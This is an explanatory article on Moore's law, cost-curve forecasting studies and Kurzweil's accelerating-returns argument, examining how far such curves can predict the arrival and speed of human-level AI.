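# Moore's law and accelerating-change models as tools for forecasting AI, and why arguments about AI takeoff set them aside

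## What Moore's law says and where it stands

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on an integrated circuit doubles at a regular interval, about every two years since 1975. An integrated circuit, or chip, is a small piece of semiconductor, usually silicon, that carries an electronic circuit. Most of its components are transistors, which act as switches. The law is named after Gordon Moore, who directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. Moore's law describes the output of an industry, and no law of physics requires it to hold.

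Moore's law matters to the study of artificial intelligence because people have used it, and similar curves, to forecast when machines will match human ability. They extend a measured curve forward without modelling what causes it, a method called trend extrapolation. The inventor Ray Kurzweil widened Moore's law into a general claim that technology accelerates along predictable curves, and used those curves to predict when human-level AI would arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, holds that such curves measure what human researchers produce and so cannot show what happens once machines do the research. Their disagreement most affects forecasts of how quickly AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, a period called AI takeoff. One proposed route to a fast takeoff is an intelligence explosion, in which machine intelligence grows rapidly because AI systems design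 better AI systems. People on every side of this argument appeal to Moore's law, often without saying which of several quantities they mean.

### The forecast of 1965

Moore (1965) wrote *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* to convince readers of a trade magazine that chips would become the cheap way to build electronics. This was far from obvious, because chips were then so expensive that only the military could afford them, as Moore recalled in a public conversation transcribed by Microprocessor Report (2005).

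Moore's argument was about manufacturing cost. A simple circuit needs a piece of silicon and a package, which cost about the same however many components they hold, so adding components lowers the cost of each one. Past some point, adding more raises it, because a more complex circuit is more likely to contain a flaw and the manufacturer has to throw more chips away. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at 50 components per circuit. Moore estimated that this number had been roughly doubling each year, saw no reason for the rate to change for at least ten years, and projected 65,000 components for 1975. He also expected the manufacturing cost of a component to fall to a tenth of its 1965 level by 1970.

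Moore drew his line through only five points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. The management scholar Mollick (2006), who interviewed Moore for a history of the law, adds that the last point came from a product that Fairchild was still developing and had not yet released. One transistor in 1959, doubled every year, gives 65,536 in 1975. Moore said of the prediction in the 2005 conversation, "I never had any idea it was going to be at all precise."

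The 1965 forecast therefore concerned the number of components per chip at which each component costs least, not the largest number engineers can fit on a chip or the speed of the resulting computer. Most later versions of the law leave out cost, and that omission matters a good deal for judging where the law stands today.

### The revision of 1975

Ten years later, Moore (1975) identified the sources of this growth in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*. Complexity had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20, and finer lines, which let engineers pack components closer together, accounted for a factor of 32. Together these explained a factor of 640, leaving a factor of about 100. Moore credited the remainder to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that gave more of the surface to working components and less to the insulation and wiring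 between them.

Cleverness of this sort has a limit, because designers can use up wasted space only once. In the densest chips of 1975, charge-coupled memories, the components already sat almost edge to edge, and Moore thought better packing could contribute at most another factor of four. After that, growth would have to come from larger chips and narrower lines, which together had yielded a factor of 640 in sixteen years, or a doubling roughly every 21 months. Moore suggested that the rate might be about one doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

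Moore based his 1975 forecast on the causes of the growth in components per chip, whereas in 1965 he had extended a trend line. He had counted charge-coupled memories among those causes, but they failed in the market because traces of radioactivity in their packaging corrupted the stored data. According to Mollick, growth therefore slowed almost at once instead of around 1980. Moore was right about the new growth rate, but chips held fewer components than he had predicted.

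Mollick draws a stronger conclusion, that Moore's law is a series of different laws that replaced one another as the industry changed. The 1965 version described the number of components per chip at which each component was cheapest, while Moore's 1975 graph showed the most complex chips on sale. The graph had no points for 1965 to 1968 because Moore could find no product from those years that came close to what factories could make. By the early 1980s people understood the law to describe the density of memory chips, and later the speed of processors as well. For memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, Mollick measured a doubling time of about 26 months. Components per chip did rise enormously, but the law's apparent record of holding since 1965 depends partly on these redefinitions.

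### Where eighteen months comes from, and what it does to a forecast

Many popular accounts give the doubling time as 18 months. In a 1997 interview, Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*, Moore said, "I never said 18 months." None of the authors Mollick asked could trace the figure to a source. In a conference speech reported by eWeek, Moore credited it to David House, a colleague at Intel. eWeek stated House's claim in terms of the number of transistors, but the reasoning behind it concerns performance. If the number of transistors doubles every two years and smaller transistors also switch faster, a chip's performance doubles in less than two years.

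The difference between 18 months and two years sounds like a quibble. It isn't one, because doubling compounds. For a quantity that starts at N0 and doubles every d years, the amount after t years is

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/d)

Over 20 years (t = 20), a quantity that doubles every two years (d = 2) doubles ten times and grows 1,024-fold. If it doubles every 18 months (d = 1.5), it doubles thirteen and a third times and grows about 10,300-fold, so two forecasts starting from the same chip differ by a factor of ten. Mollick's doubling time of 26 months gives only about 600-fold growth.

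Forecasters often assume that human-level AI needs a certain level of computing power, N, and solve the formula for the time until the curve reaches it. This gives t = d × log2(N/N0), so the waiting time is proportional to the doubling time, d. If the required level is a million times today's, or about twenty doublings away, the curve reaches it in 30 years with a doubling time of 1.5 years and in 40 years with a doubling time of two years.

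### Four quantities under one name

Component count is the subject of Moore's law proper. Writers often let it stand for three other quantities, each with its own history.

A processor's clock speed, the number of basic steps it takes per second, can change while its number of components stays the same. So can the other factors that determine how fast it runs. Mollick gives the example of Intel's 486 processor, which carried out 20 million instructions per second in 1989. Improved models with the same number of transistors reached 27 million in 1990 and 41 million in 1991.

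According to Koomey's law, named after the researcher Jonathan Koomey, the amount of computation a machine performs per unit of energy doubles about every year and a half. Koomey found that the rate was similar in the vacuum-tube era, before silicon chips existed, so shrinking transistors cannot be the only cause of the trend.

Price-performance, the amount of computation a fixed sum of money buys, depends on markets as well as engineering. In the 1997 interview, Moore remarked that the price of memory chips had fallen by 80 per cent in a year. Because of a glut, the same money bought five times as much memory. Price-performance has improved greatly over the long run because chips have improved, but a few years of price data can make that improvement look faster or slower than it is.

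These quantities moved roughly together for decades, so confusing them did little harm, but even then they moved at different rates. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* gives a doubling time of 1.5 years for the computing capacity of personal computers between 1975 and 2009, against two years for the number of transistors. Over those 34 years, the difference compounds to a factor of about fifty. A forecaster who wants to know how much computation an AI developer can afford needs price-performance and a separate estimate of how much the developer will spend.

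### Why clock speeds stalled

For about thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster and cooler. Moore noted in 1965 that a smaller circuit can run faster for the same power per unit of area. Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, worked out the rule in 1974, and engineers now call it Dennard scaling.

Suppose that engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor k and lower its operating voltage by the same factor. Its area falls by k². Its capacitance, which sets how much charge has to move at each switch, falls by k, and it can switch k times as often. The power that a switching transistor draws is proportional to

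capacitance × voltage² × frequency

so it changes by (1/k) × (1/k²) × k, which is 1/k². Power falls exactly as fast as area, and the heat coming off each square millimetre stays the same. With k = 1.4, a single generation of shrinking put twice as many transistors on the same chip and ran them 40 per cent faster, with no increase in total power. House's 18 months depended on this bargain.

Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s because designers could no longer lower the voltage much. A transistor that works at too low a voltage never switches fully off, so current leaks through it all the time, and this leakage had become a serious share of power use. With the voltage fixed, power per transistor changes by (1/k) × 1 × k, so it doesn't fall, while the number of transistors per square millimetre still grows by k². With k = 1.4, the heat per unit of area doubles in every generation, and chips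 were already close to the limit of what a fan could cool.

Designers responded by holding clock speeds at a few gigahertz. Leakage did not prevent them from making transistors smaller, so component counts kept rising, and they used the extra transistors for larger on-chip memories and for several processors working in parallel. Graphics processors, which run most of today's AI, extend this parallel approach to thousands of simple units. Only programs that can split their work into parallel pieces kept getting faster at roughly the old pace.

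### What kept the doubling going

Once manufacturers had exhausted the gains from packing components more cleverly, most further progress came from making the components smaller. Manufacturers print circuits onto silicon with light, and each generation of equipment prints finer lines. They expected this method to fail in the mid-1980s, according to Mollick, and some firms developed expensive replacements. Steady refinement kept it in use long after that.

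The cost of this progress has grown too. Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, holds that the price of a chip factory also rises exponentially, and it is usually said to double every four years. Moore remembered when the idea of a billion-dollar factory caused alarm. By 1997 Intel was building plants at more than $2.5 billion each, and its annual research spending had risen from about $1.9 billion to $2.5 billion in a single year. He estimated research spending across the industry at $20 to $30 billion a year. Advances that engineers had once made "relatively casually", he said, now took teams of people with doctorates. A graph of Moore's law shows the growth in component counts but not the steep rise in money and effort behind it.

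A social mechanism also helped sustain the law. Moore said in the same interview that it had become in one respect a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive, so they put in the effort. Industry associations drew up roadmaps for keeping to it. This planning began later than people tend to assume, since Moore told Mollick that in 1975 he did not think anybody was planning a business around the forecast.

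Mollick dates the change to the arrival of Japanese competitors in the memory market, and his best evidence is the 64K memory chip of around 1980. American manufacturers tried to get ahead by using techniques meant for the next generation of chips, but ran into delays. Earlier, such delays would have pushed the whole generation back, because few other firms could have supplied the market. This time the Japanese firms upgraded their existing designs, reached the market almost two years before most of the Americans, and captured it. By 1983 they held three quarters of world sales of such memory. A manufacturer could now lose the market by trying to get ahead of Moore's law as well as by falling behind it.

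This partly explains why the line is so straight. A trend that firms treat as a schedule looks more regular than the underlying engineering, and will keep looking regular as long as they can afford to stay on schedule. Moore's law is therefore weak evidence that technologies without such a schedule will improve as regularly.

### Chips in 2026

Progress in chip density has slowed since about 2010. The extent of the slowdown is clearest at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips for other firms. Its current leading processes belong to the "2-nanometre" family, and its next full generation is A14. These names no longer measure any part of the transistor. TSMC expects trial production of A14 in 2027 and volume production in 2028 (Chen 2026, *TSMC says A14 process on track for 2028 volume production*).

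TSMC says A14 will run up to 14 per cent faster than N2P, an improved version of its 2-nanometre process, or use up to 23 per cent less power (Shilov, *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design*, 2026). It will also fit 1.28 times as much on-chip memory into the same area, according to IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026), a Chinese news report on the roadmap that TSMC presented in Munich in November. Schilling, in *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund*, calls the move from N2P to A14 "full node scaling", the trade's term for a complete new generation. In Dennard's day, a full generation doubled density and raised speed by 40 per cent at the same time. At 1.28 times per generation, memory density would take almost three generations to double. Memory cells have become harder to shrink than logic circuits, so this figure probably understates the gain for a whole chip.

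Some of the improvement now comes from changes other than shrinking transistors. TSMC's A16 process, due to enter mass production around the end of 2026, is essentially N2P with the power wiring moved to the back of the silicon, which frees the front for signals. This yields up to 10 per cent more speed or 20 per cent less power, mostly on large, power-hungry chips, and demand for those currently comes only from AI. Nvidia is reportedly the first customer. For 2029 TSMC plans A12, which makes the same change to A14, and promises 2.3 times the energy efficiency of N3P, a process already in use in 2026. At Koomey's old rate, efficiency would have risen that much in under two years, though TSMC's figure compares only manufacturing processes and excludes gains from chip design.

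Cost per transistor is harder to establish, because manufacturers do not publish it. IT之家 reports an expectation that prices for wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips, will rise by as much as 20 per cent in 2027. That figure gives a sense of scale, though it is not a price for A14. If a new process fitted 1.28 times as much memory onto a wafer that cost 20 per cent more, each bit would be only about 6 per cent cheaper. If the wafer cost 28 per cent more, there would be no saving. In either case, manufacturers would still be adding components to their chips, but the cost of each component, the measure Moore used in 1965, would fall little or not at all.

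Manufacturers can also add components by combining several chips in one package. TSMC's CoWoS technology sets chips side by side on a shared base with very dense wiring, and its SoIC technology stacks them. *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (Shilov, 2026) includes both among the bottlenecks that the company is trying to clear, alongside its new 2-nanometre factories. Moore foresaw something similar in 1965, when he wrote that it might prove cheaper to build large systems from smaller functions, packaged separately and then connected. Smaller chips waste less silicon on flaws, by the same reasoning about yield that produced his original curve. But doubling the silicon in a package roughly doubles the cost of the silicon, whereas shrinking components let manufacturers add more of them at almost no extra cost.

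Components per package can rise steadily while components per dollar barely change, which helps to explain how informed people can disagree about whether Moore's law is over. In September 2022, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, thought it was dead, while Pat Gelsinger, then the head of Intel, thought it was still alive.

### Three shapes of growth

A slowdown like this one raises the question of what kind of curve the data followed. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so the quantity multiplies by the same factor over any two periods of equal length. S-shaped growth is almost exponential at first, then flattens as it nears a ceiling. Hyperbolic growth has a shrinking doubling time, so its formula reaches infinity at a finite date. The table gives an example of each, starting from 1.

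| Year (t) | Exponential: 2^t | S-shaped: 100 / (1 + 99 × 2^(−t)) | Hyperbolic: 10 / (10 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 64 | 39 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 256 | 72 | 5 |
| 9 | 512 | 84 | 10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91 | no finite value |

For the first four years, the exponential and S-shaped columns are so close that ordinary measurement error could hide the difference, even though the S-shaped curve has a ceiling of 100. The hyperbolic column has the lowest values for most of the decade. Its first doubling takes five years, the next two and a half, and the next one and a quarter, and it overtakes the other two only in the final months. Some models of an intelligence explosion produce a hyperbolic curve because each improvement in AI shortens the wait for the next. No real process can follow that curve to infinity, so such a model also needs an account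 of what eventually runs short.

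## How accurately technology curves have predicted

An S-shaped curve looks exponential early on, so a close fit to past data is weak evidence about the future. Hindcasting is a harder test, which forecasts the later part of a record using only the earlier part and measures the error. Since 2013 a group around the complexity scientist J. Doyne Farmer, first at the Santa Fe Institute and later at Oxford, has run such tests on dozens of technologies, and the strongest case for trend extrapolation rests on their results.

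### Two laws of falling cost

To compare products as different as beer and memory chips, the group used the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit. They also generalised Moore's law to mean that a technology's cost falls by the same percentage every year:

cost = B × e^(−mt)

Here t is time in years, m is the rate of decline and B is a constant. The cost falls with time alone.

The rival law is older. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied aeroplane manufacture, related cost to cumulative production, x, the number of units ever made:

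cost = B × x^(−w)

Under Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by the same fraction, 1 − 2^(−w), known as the learning rate. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated w at 0.38 for solar panels, a cut of about 23 per cent per doubling, and at 0.85 for transistors, a cut of about 44 per cent.

Wright attributed his law to workers gaining experience and getting better tools. He considered only improvements in manufacturing a fixed design, as *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out, and later users extended the law to new designs. Engineers now apply it even where there is no commercial production to learn from. For example, *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) includes it in cost projections for fusion plants.

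### The test of 2013

For *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected 10 to 39 years of cost and production records for each of 62 technologies, mostly in chemicals, energy and hardware. They compared six formulas: Moore's law; Wright's law; Wright's law with a one-year delay; Goddard's rule, in which cost depends only on the current year's production; and two hybrids.

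For each technology and formula, they picked a past year, fitted the formula to the data before it, and forecast the cost in every later year. They scored each forecast by the difference between the logarithms of the actual and predicted costs. This measures the error as a ratio, so predicting twice the true cost counts the same as predicting half of it. In base-10 logarithms, an error of 0.5 means the forecast was off by a factor of about three.

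The exercise produced 37,745 errors, measured on a logarithmic scale. Their square roots started at an average of 0.16 to 0.19, depending on the formula, and rose by about 0.025 with each additional year of the forecast. The paper summarises this as growth of 2.5 per cent per year, which is easy to misread as the error in the cost itself. Converted back to costs, the typical error is about 10 per cent after one year, a factor of 1.5 after ten years and a factor of nearly three after twenty.

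Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's rule did worse over short periods, and the hybrid of Wright's and Goddard's rules did worse over long ones. The other hybrid, which combined time with cumulative production, fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that the team dropped it. All these differences were small. Forecast error varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, so a forecaster gains little by choosing carefully among the formulas.

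Computing is also less exceptional than people tend to think. Its costs fell unusually fast, but the costs of beer and gas pipelines followed the same kind of curve more slowly.

### Why the two laws are hard to tell apart

It is odd that two laws with such different explanations should forecast almost equally well. Devendra Sahal had worked out the reason in 1979. Suppose that cumulative production grows exponentially:

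x = A × e^(gt)

Then t = ln(x/A) / g. Putting this into Moore's law gives

cost = B × (x/A)^(−m/g)

which is Wright's law with w = m/g. Whenever production grows exponentially, anything that obeys one law obeys the other too.

The data fit this closely. Lafond and colleagues estimate that the logarithm of the cost of solar panels fell by 0.121 a year while the logarithm of cumulative production rose by 0.318. The ratio of these rates is 0.38, the same as the value of w they measured directly. For transistors, the ratio is 0.86 and the measured value is 0.85.

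Irregular production could make the laws easier to tell apart, but cumulative totals smooth out most of the irregularity. If a factory halves its output in a bad year, the total number of units it has made still rises. For magnesium, the standard deviation of yearly growth was 0.63 for production and 0.21 for cumulative production.

Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison on 51 technologies and again found Wright's law only slightly more accurate. Their test also favored Wright's law because it used the true future production, which a real forecaster would have to guess. For business-as-usual forecasts, they judged Moore's law just as good and more convenient.

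The choice between Moore's law and Wright's law matters when production stops growing at its usual rate. Nagy and colleagues give the example of solar panels, whose production was doubling about every three years. If production suddenly grew faster, Wright's law would predict that costs fall faster too, while Moore's law would predict that they keep falling at the same rate. Their database had too few such cases to show which prediction is right. A good fit to Wright's law also doesn't prove that production lowers costs, because lower prices lead people to buy more. It is therefore still unclear whether progress depends on time or on accumulated effort, and forecasters of AI takeoff disagree about a similar question.

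### How error grows with time

A forecast is much more useful if it comes with a reliable estimate of its own error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived one from a simple model. Let y be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Each year, y changes by a constant drift, μ, which is negative for an improving technology, plus a random shock, n, with standard deviation K. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. After a bad year, the next year's fall starts from the cost reached that year. Under the trend lines in the 2013 test, the cost would instead return to its old line.

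Farmer and Lafond forecast a technology's cost by averaging its last m yearly changes and extending that average forward from the latest cost. Such a forecast can go wrong in two ways.

- New shocks accumulate. Each has a variance of K², so over τ years they add up to K²τ.
- The estimated drift is slightly off. An average of m noisy changes has a variance of K²/m, and because the forecaster repeats the same mistake every year, it contributes K²τ²/m.

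Adding the two gives the expected squared error:

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The parts are equal when τ = m, that is, when someone forecasts as far ahead as the record goes back. Beyond that point, uncertainty about the slope dominates. With K = 0.15, a forecast 20 years ahead from five yearly changes has a standard error of 1.5 in logarithms, or a factor of 4.5. With 33 yearly changes to average, the factor drops to 2.3. (For short records Farmer and Lafond add a further correction, because K is then a rough estimate too.)

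"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" tested the formula on 53 technologies. It used six years of data at a time to make every possible forecast up to 20 years ahead, 6,391 in all. It then divided each error by the technology's K, the volatility of its yearly changes in log cost, so that errors for transistors and milk could be compared. The errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

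The likely reason is that shocks persist, so one bad year tends to lead to another. Farmer and Lafond therefore let a share, θ, of each year's shock carry over into the next. Setting θ to 0.63 brought the predicted errors into line with the real ones at almost every horizon. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they picked θ to produce it. The average value across individual technologies was only about 0.25, which fitted the errors poorly. The test better supports the formula's shape, since errors grew with the horizon at the expected rate and shrank as expected when the forecasts used longer records. Forecasts of more than about 11 years also showed some sign of bias, with real progress a little slower than predicted.

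### A worked forecast

Farmer and Lafond applied the model to solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. They had 33 yearly changes, with a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. For 2030, 17 years ahead, the central forecast is

0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17) = $0.15 per watt

If each year's shock is independent, the squared error is 0.15² × (17 + 17²/33), which gives a standard error of 0.76. When shocks carry over, the formula becomes

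K² / (1 + θ²) × [(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m) − 2θ]

and the standard error rises to 1.03. The table shows what this does to the forecast, taking two standard errors on either side as the 95 per cent range.

| Solar panels in 2030 | Independent shocks | Shocks carry over (θ = 0.63) |
|---|---|---|
| Central forecast | $0.15 | $0.15 |
| 95 per cent range | $0.03 to $0.69 | $0.02 to $1.18 |
| Chance of costing at least as much as in 2013 | about 1% | about 5% |

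The range for solar panels, from two cents to more than a dollar, is wide, but chips improve faster and more steadily. For transistors, Farmer and Lafond measured a drift of −0.50 and a K of 0.24, which give a standard error of 1.15 ten years ahead, or a factor of about three. At that drift the cost falls threefold in a little over two years, so a forecast of when transistors will reach a given price should be off by about two years either way, compared with about seven for solar panels. This smaller error is why computing curves appeal to people who want to predict when something will happen.

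Expert judgement, the usual alternative to extrapolating past costs, can be less accurate. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were always too low, by a factor of roughly three. They recommend using both methods, and say that a model that uses more information than past costs should be able to outperform theirs.

The model forecasts poorly when a trend ends. If the cost of a transistor stopped falling for ten years, which is conceivable given the small savings from recent chip generations, the forecast would be off by more than four standard errors. Under the model, an error that large is practically impossible. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that trends sometimes break, but answer that the breaks in their data were not large or common enough to spoil the forecasts overall.

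### Newer tests

The most ambitious recent test covers how widely people use a technology, and so includes the point at which growth flattens. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) assembled records of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that a single S-shaped formula described the spread of nearly all of them. Forecasts made when a technology had reached only 5 per cent of its final level of use were typically accurate to within a factor of two, even decades ahead.

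The forecasts' accuracy is impressive, with some qualifications. Forecasters can only tell afterwards when a technology was at 5 per cent. Only 68 of the 120 records had enough early data to forecast from that point, and the forecasts were somewhat overconfident until the team widened their ranges.

Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, a doctoral thesis that includes this study, also tested the usual way of fitting S-curves on simulated data. It tended to put the ceiling too low, sometimes even with 30 per cent of the curve already visible. People who see a plateau coming should therefore expect to call it too early. On the other hand, the ceiling of a young technology is hard to estimate by any method. Solar power is still almost indistinguishable from noisy exponential growth, and the team's 90 per cent range for its output in 2050 runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours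 a year. (A petawatt-hour is a trillion kilowatt-hours, and the world generated 31 of them as electricity in 2024.)

Solar power also shows how extrapolation can go wrong. In an aside in their 2015 paper, Farmer and Lafond extended the growth of solar energy and found that it would supply a fifth of the world's energy consumption by 2027. In 2024 solar panels produced 1.9 petawatt-hours, between 2 and 3 per cent of the useful energy people consumed, and output was growing by about 30 per cent a year. At that pace, solar will fall far short of a fifth by 2027. The International Energy Agency scenario that they criticised as too cautious gave solar panels 16 per cent of electricity in 2050, which looks much too low because panels already supplied about 6 per cent in 2024. Farmer and Lafond had tested their method on costs and said they had no equivalent for production.

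The laws agree less well when economists apply them to whole countries. *Technological knowledge progress* fitted them to 66 developing and emerging economies from 1995 to 2017. Some of the formulas implied that technological knowledge doubles in about five years, but in Wright's law slow learning delayed the doubling by 18 years. The earlier tests measured product costs rather than technological knowledge, so this result does not overturn them, but it suggests that the laws' success may not extend to technology in general.

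### What the tests leave out

All these datasets favour technologies that succeeded. Lafond and colleagues say that theirs is not a representative sample, because it comes from experience curves that other researchers had already published. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including nuclear power. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar cells were first put to practical use on a satellite in 1958. Since then the price of solar panels has fallen by a factor of more than 2,000, while the cost of nuclear electricity has doubled or tripled. Nobody in 1960 could have known which of the two would get cheaper. The hindcasts therefore measure how well one can forecast a technology that is going to improve, but not how well one can identify such a technology in advance.

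The sample is also narrower than its size suggests. Of the 53 technologies that remained, 39 are chemicals or metals, and only four are classed as hardware: transistors, memory chips, hard disks and laser diodes. Many of the chemical records stop in 1972, when the book they came from was published, a year before the first oil shock.

A cost curve can forecast the price of a given amount of computation in 2035, but not what anyone will be able to do with it. The hindcasts also did not test any assumption about how much computation human-level AI requires. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* had a poor record of picking breakthrough technologies, but suggested that tracking rapid improvement in components such as chips might work better.

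There is hardly any record to check for AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, accept that trends in computing power carry real predictive information, but point out that forecasts of human-level AI lack past predictions with known outcomes from which to judge their accuracy. Lafond's group at INET Oxford is now extending its work to the spread and performance of AI.

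Finally, people did the research behind every curve in these tests. Chip designers came to rely heavily on software during the years the transistor record covers, but engineers still decided what to try next. The hindcasts show that progress is fairly steady under those conditions. They include no case in which something faster replaced the researchers, which is the change Yudkowsky's objection is about.

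## Kurzweil's case for accelerating change

Farmer's group tested technologies one at a time, whereas Ray Kurzweil claims that technology as a whole speeds up and will keep doing so through the arrival of machine intelligence and after it. He named this the law of accelerating returns in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and set it out in full in an essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). Two later books build on it, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

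Kurzweil, an inventor of speech recognition systems, had noticed that technology businesses often fail because they release a product at the wrong time, not because they can't build it, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*. He wanted a way to tell when things would become possible, and he came to rely most on the price-performance curve.

### How the law works

Kurzweil argues that innovation accelerates through feedback, as people use the tools from each round to build the next. His example in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) is computer design. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but by 2004 they were designing computers on other computers, which worked out many of the details. He adds that innovators try to improve things by multiples instead of by fixed amounts. Anything that improves in proportion to its present level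 grows exponentially.

Kurzweil accepts that no single technology can keep improving exponentially forever. Each one follows an S-curve that flattens as engineers exhaust the method's potential. They then switch to a different method, which starts a new S-curve, and the chain of S-curves adds up to one long exponential. As Kurzweil explained in another piece for Edge, the pressure to find a replacement grows as the limit approaches. Manufacturers could shrink vacuum tubes only until the tubes no longer held a vacuum, and then transistors, which work differently, replaced them. Moore's law is one S-curve in this chain, so its end would not stop the growth of computing.

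The standard objection is that exponential growth runs out of resources, as it does when rabbits fill a new habitat. Kurzweil replies that innovation draws on the growing stock of tools and the variety of human ideas and market conditions, which do not run out in the same way. Physics limits how much computation a piece of matter can perform, but he does not expect anyone to approach that limit this century.

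He also estimated in 2001 that the overall rate of progress was doubling every decade, and inferred that the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. The figure follows if progress runs at twice that rate in the first decade, four times in the second and 1,024 times in the tenth, for a total of 20,460 years. Kurzweil's evidence from computing is much firmer than the rest, because the price of a calculation can be measured and nobody has a unit for progress in general.

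### Five kinds of computer on one curve

Kurzweil plotted 49 famous calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. The machines used five types of hardware: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits. Price-performance rose through all five, but Moore's law concerns only integrated circuits.

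This is the best evidence he has. Chip companies planned around Moore's law, as Mollick showed, which helps explain why it was so regular, but the semiconductor industry did not exist in 1920 and had no roadmap in 1950. The measure also stays the same throughout, whereas people redefined Moore's law more than once. But famous machines are a sample of successes, like the technologies in the hindcasts. A census tabulator and a personal computer also do such different work that comparing their speeds involves some guesswork. The main chart in Kurzweil's 2024 book starts in 1939, with programmable computers, to make the machines easier to compare.

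Kurzweil's 2001 essay also includes a prediction that tests his proposed mechanism. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and a sixth type of hardware, three-dimensional circuits perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over. As of 2026, this hasn't happened. Manufacturers are still shrinking silicon transistors, with smaller gains per generation, and stacking finished chips as a supplement. Computing has so far kept getting cheaper along Kurzweil's curve, without the change of hardware he thought this would require.

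### Whether the growth rate itself grows

On a logarithmic chart, steady exponential growth makes a straight line. Kurzweil reported in 2001 that the 49 machines he plotted formed a line that bends upwards. Price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

He explains the bend by a second feedback loop, in which cheaper computing attracts more investment and the investment speeds up the next improvement. He wrote both loops as growth equations. Better tools alone would produce exponential growth. Adding growing budgets produces what he calls double exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially. The doubling time keeps shrinking, as it does in hyperbolic growth, but the curve stays finite at every date.

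Kurzweil's own figures have not consistently shown exponential growth speeding up. In a 1995 talk, published as *Turing's Prophecy* (2001), he said that every computer since 1890 falls on "an essentially straight line" on a logarithmic chart. He describes the chart in his 2024 book as roughly straight too. He calculates there that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005. Over 18 years, that is one doubling every 16 months, slower than the yearly doubling he reported in 2001. The formula he fitted in 2001 implies a gain of about 220,000-fold over the same period, roughly twenty times the gain he calculated. Growth therefore remained exponential but did not accelerate as the date of 2045 requires.

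### Where 2029 and 2045 come from

Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029. His criterion is the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge conversing with it in writing cannot tell it from a person. The hardware half of his argument is an extrapolation. He estimates that 10¹⁶ calculations per second are enough to reproduce what a human brain does, though others dispute this, and a timeline in Computerwoche's *Ray Kurzweil it will be everything* gives 2020 as the year $1,000 buys that much computing power. He is not very worried about errors in the brain estimate because, by his 2001 reckoning, exponential growth makes up a factor of 100 in about six years.

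Kurzweil himself says that hardware is not enough. He set aside 2020 to 2029 for developing the software, which he expected to come mainly from studying the brain. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the 2005 argument, the resolution of brain scanners and the quantity of scanning data both double every year, and working models of brain regions follow soon after the data. AI Impacts objects that this shows software improving quickly in some sense, but not that it will be ready in any particular year. It adds that other commentators disagree with Kurzweil mainly about how quickly understanding of the brain is progressing.

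Kurzweil predicts that the Singularity, which he defines as technological change so rapid and deep that it breaks the continuity of human history, will come in 2045. He derives the date by comparing the computing power the world produces each year with the combined power of all human brains. He assumes ten billion people at 10¹⁶ calculations per second each, for a total of 10²⁶ calculations per second. He also assumes that yearly spending on computing rises from $100 billion in 2005 to $1 trillion by 2030, enough to buy a billion machines at $1,000 each.

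| Calculations per second | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| What $1,000 buys | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| What the world buys in a year (a billion times as much) | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| All human brains | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| New machines compared with all brains | equal | a billion times greater |

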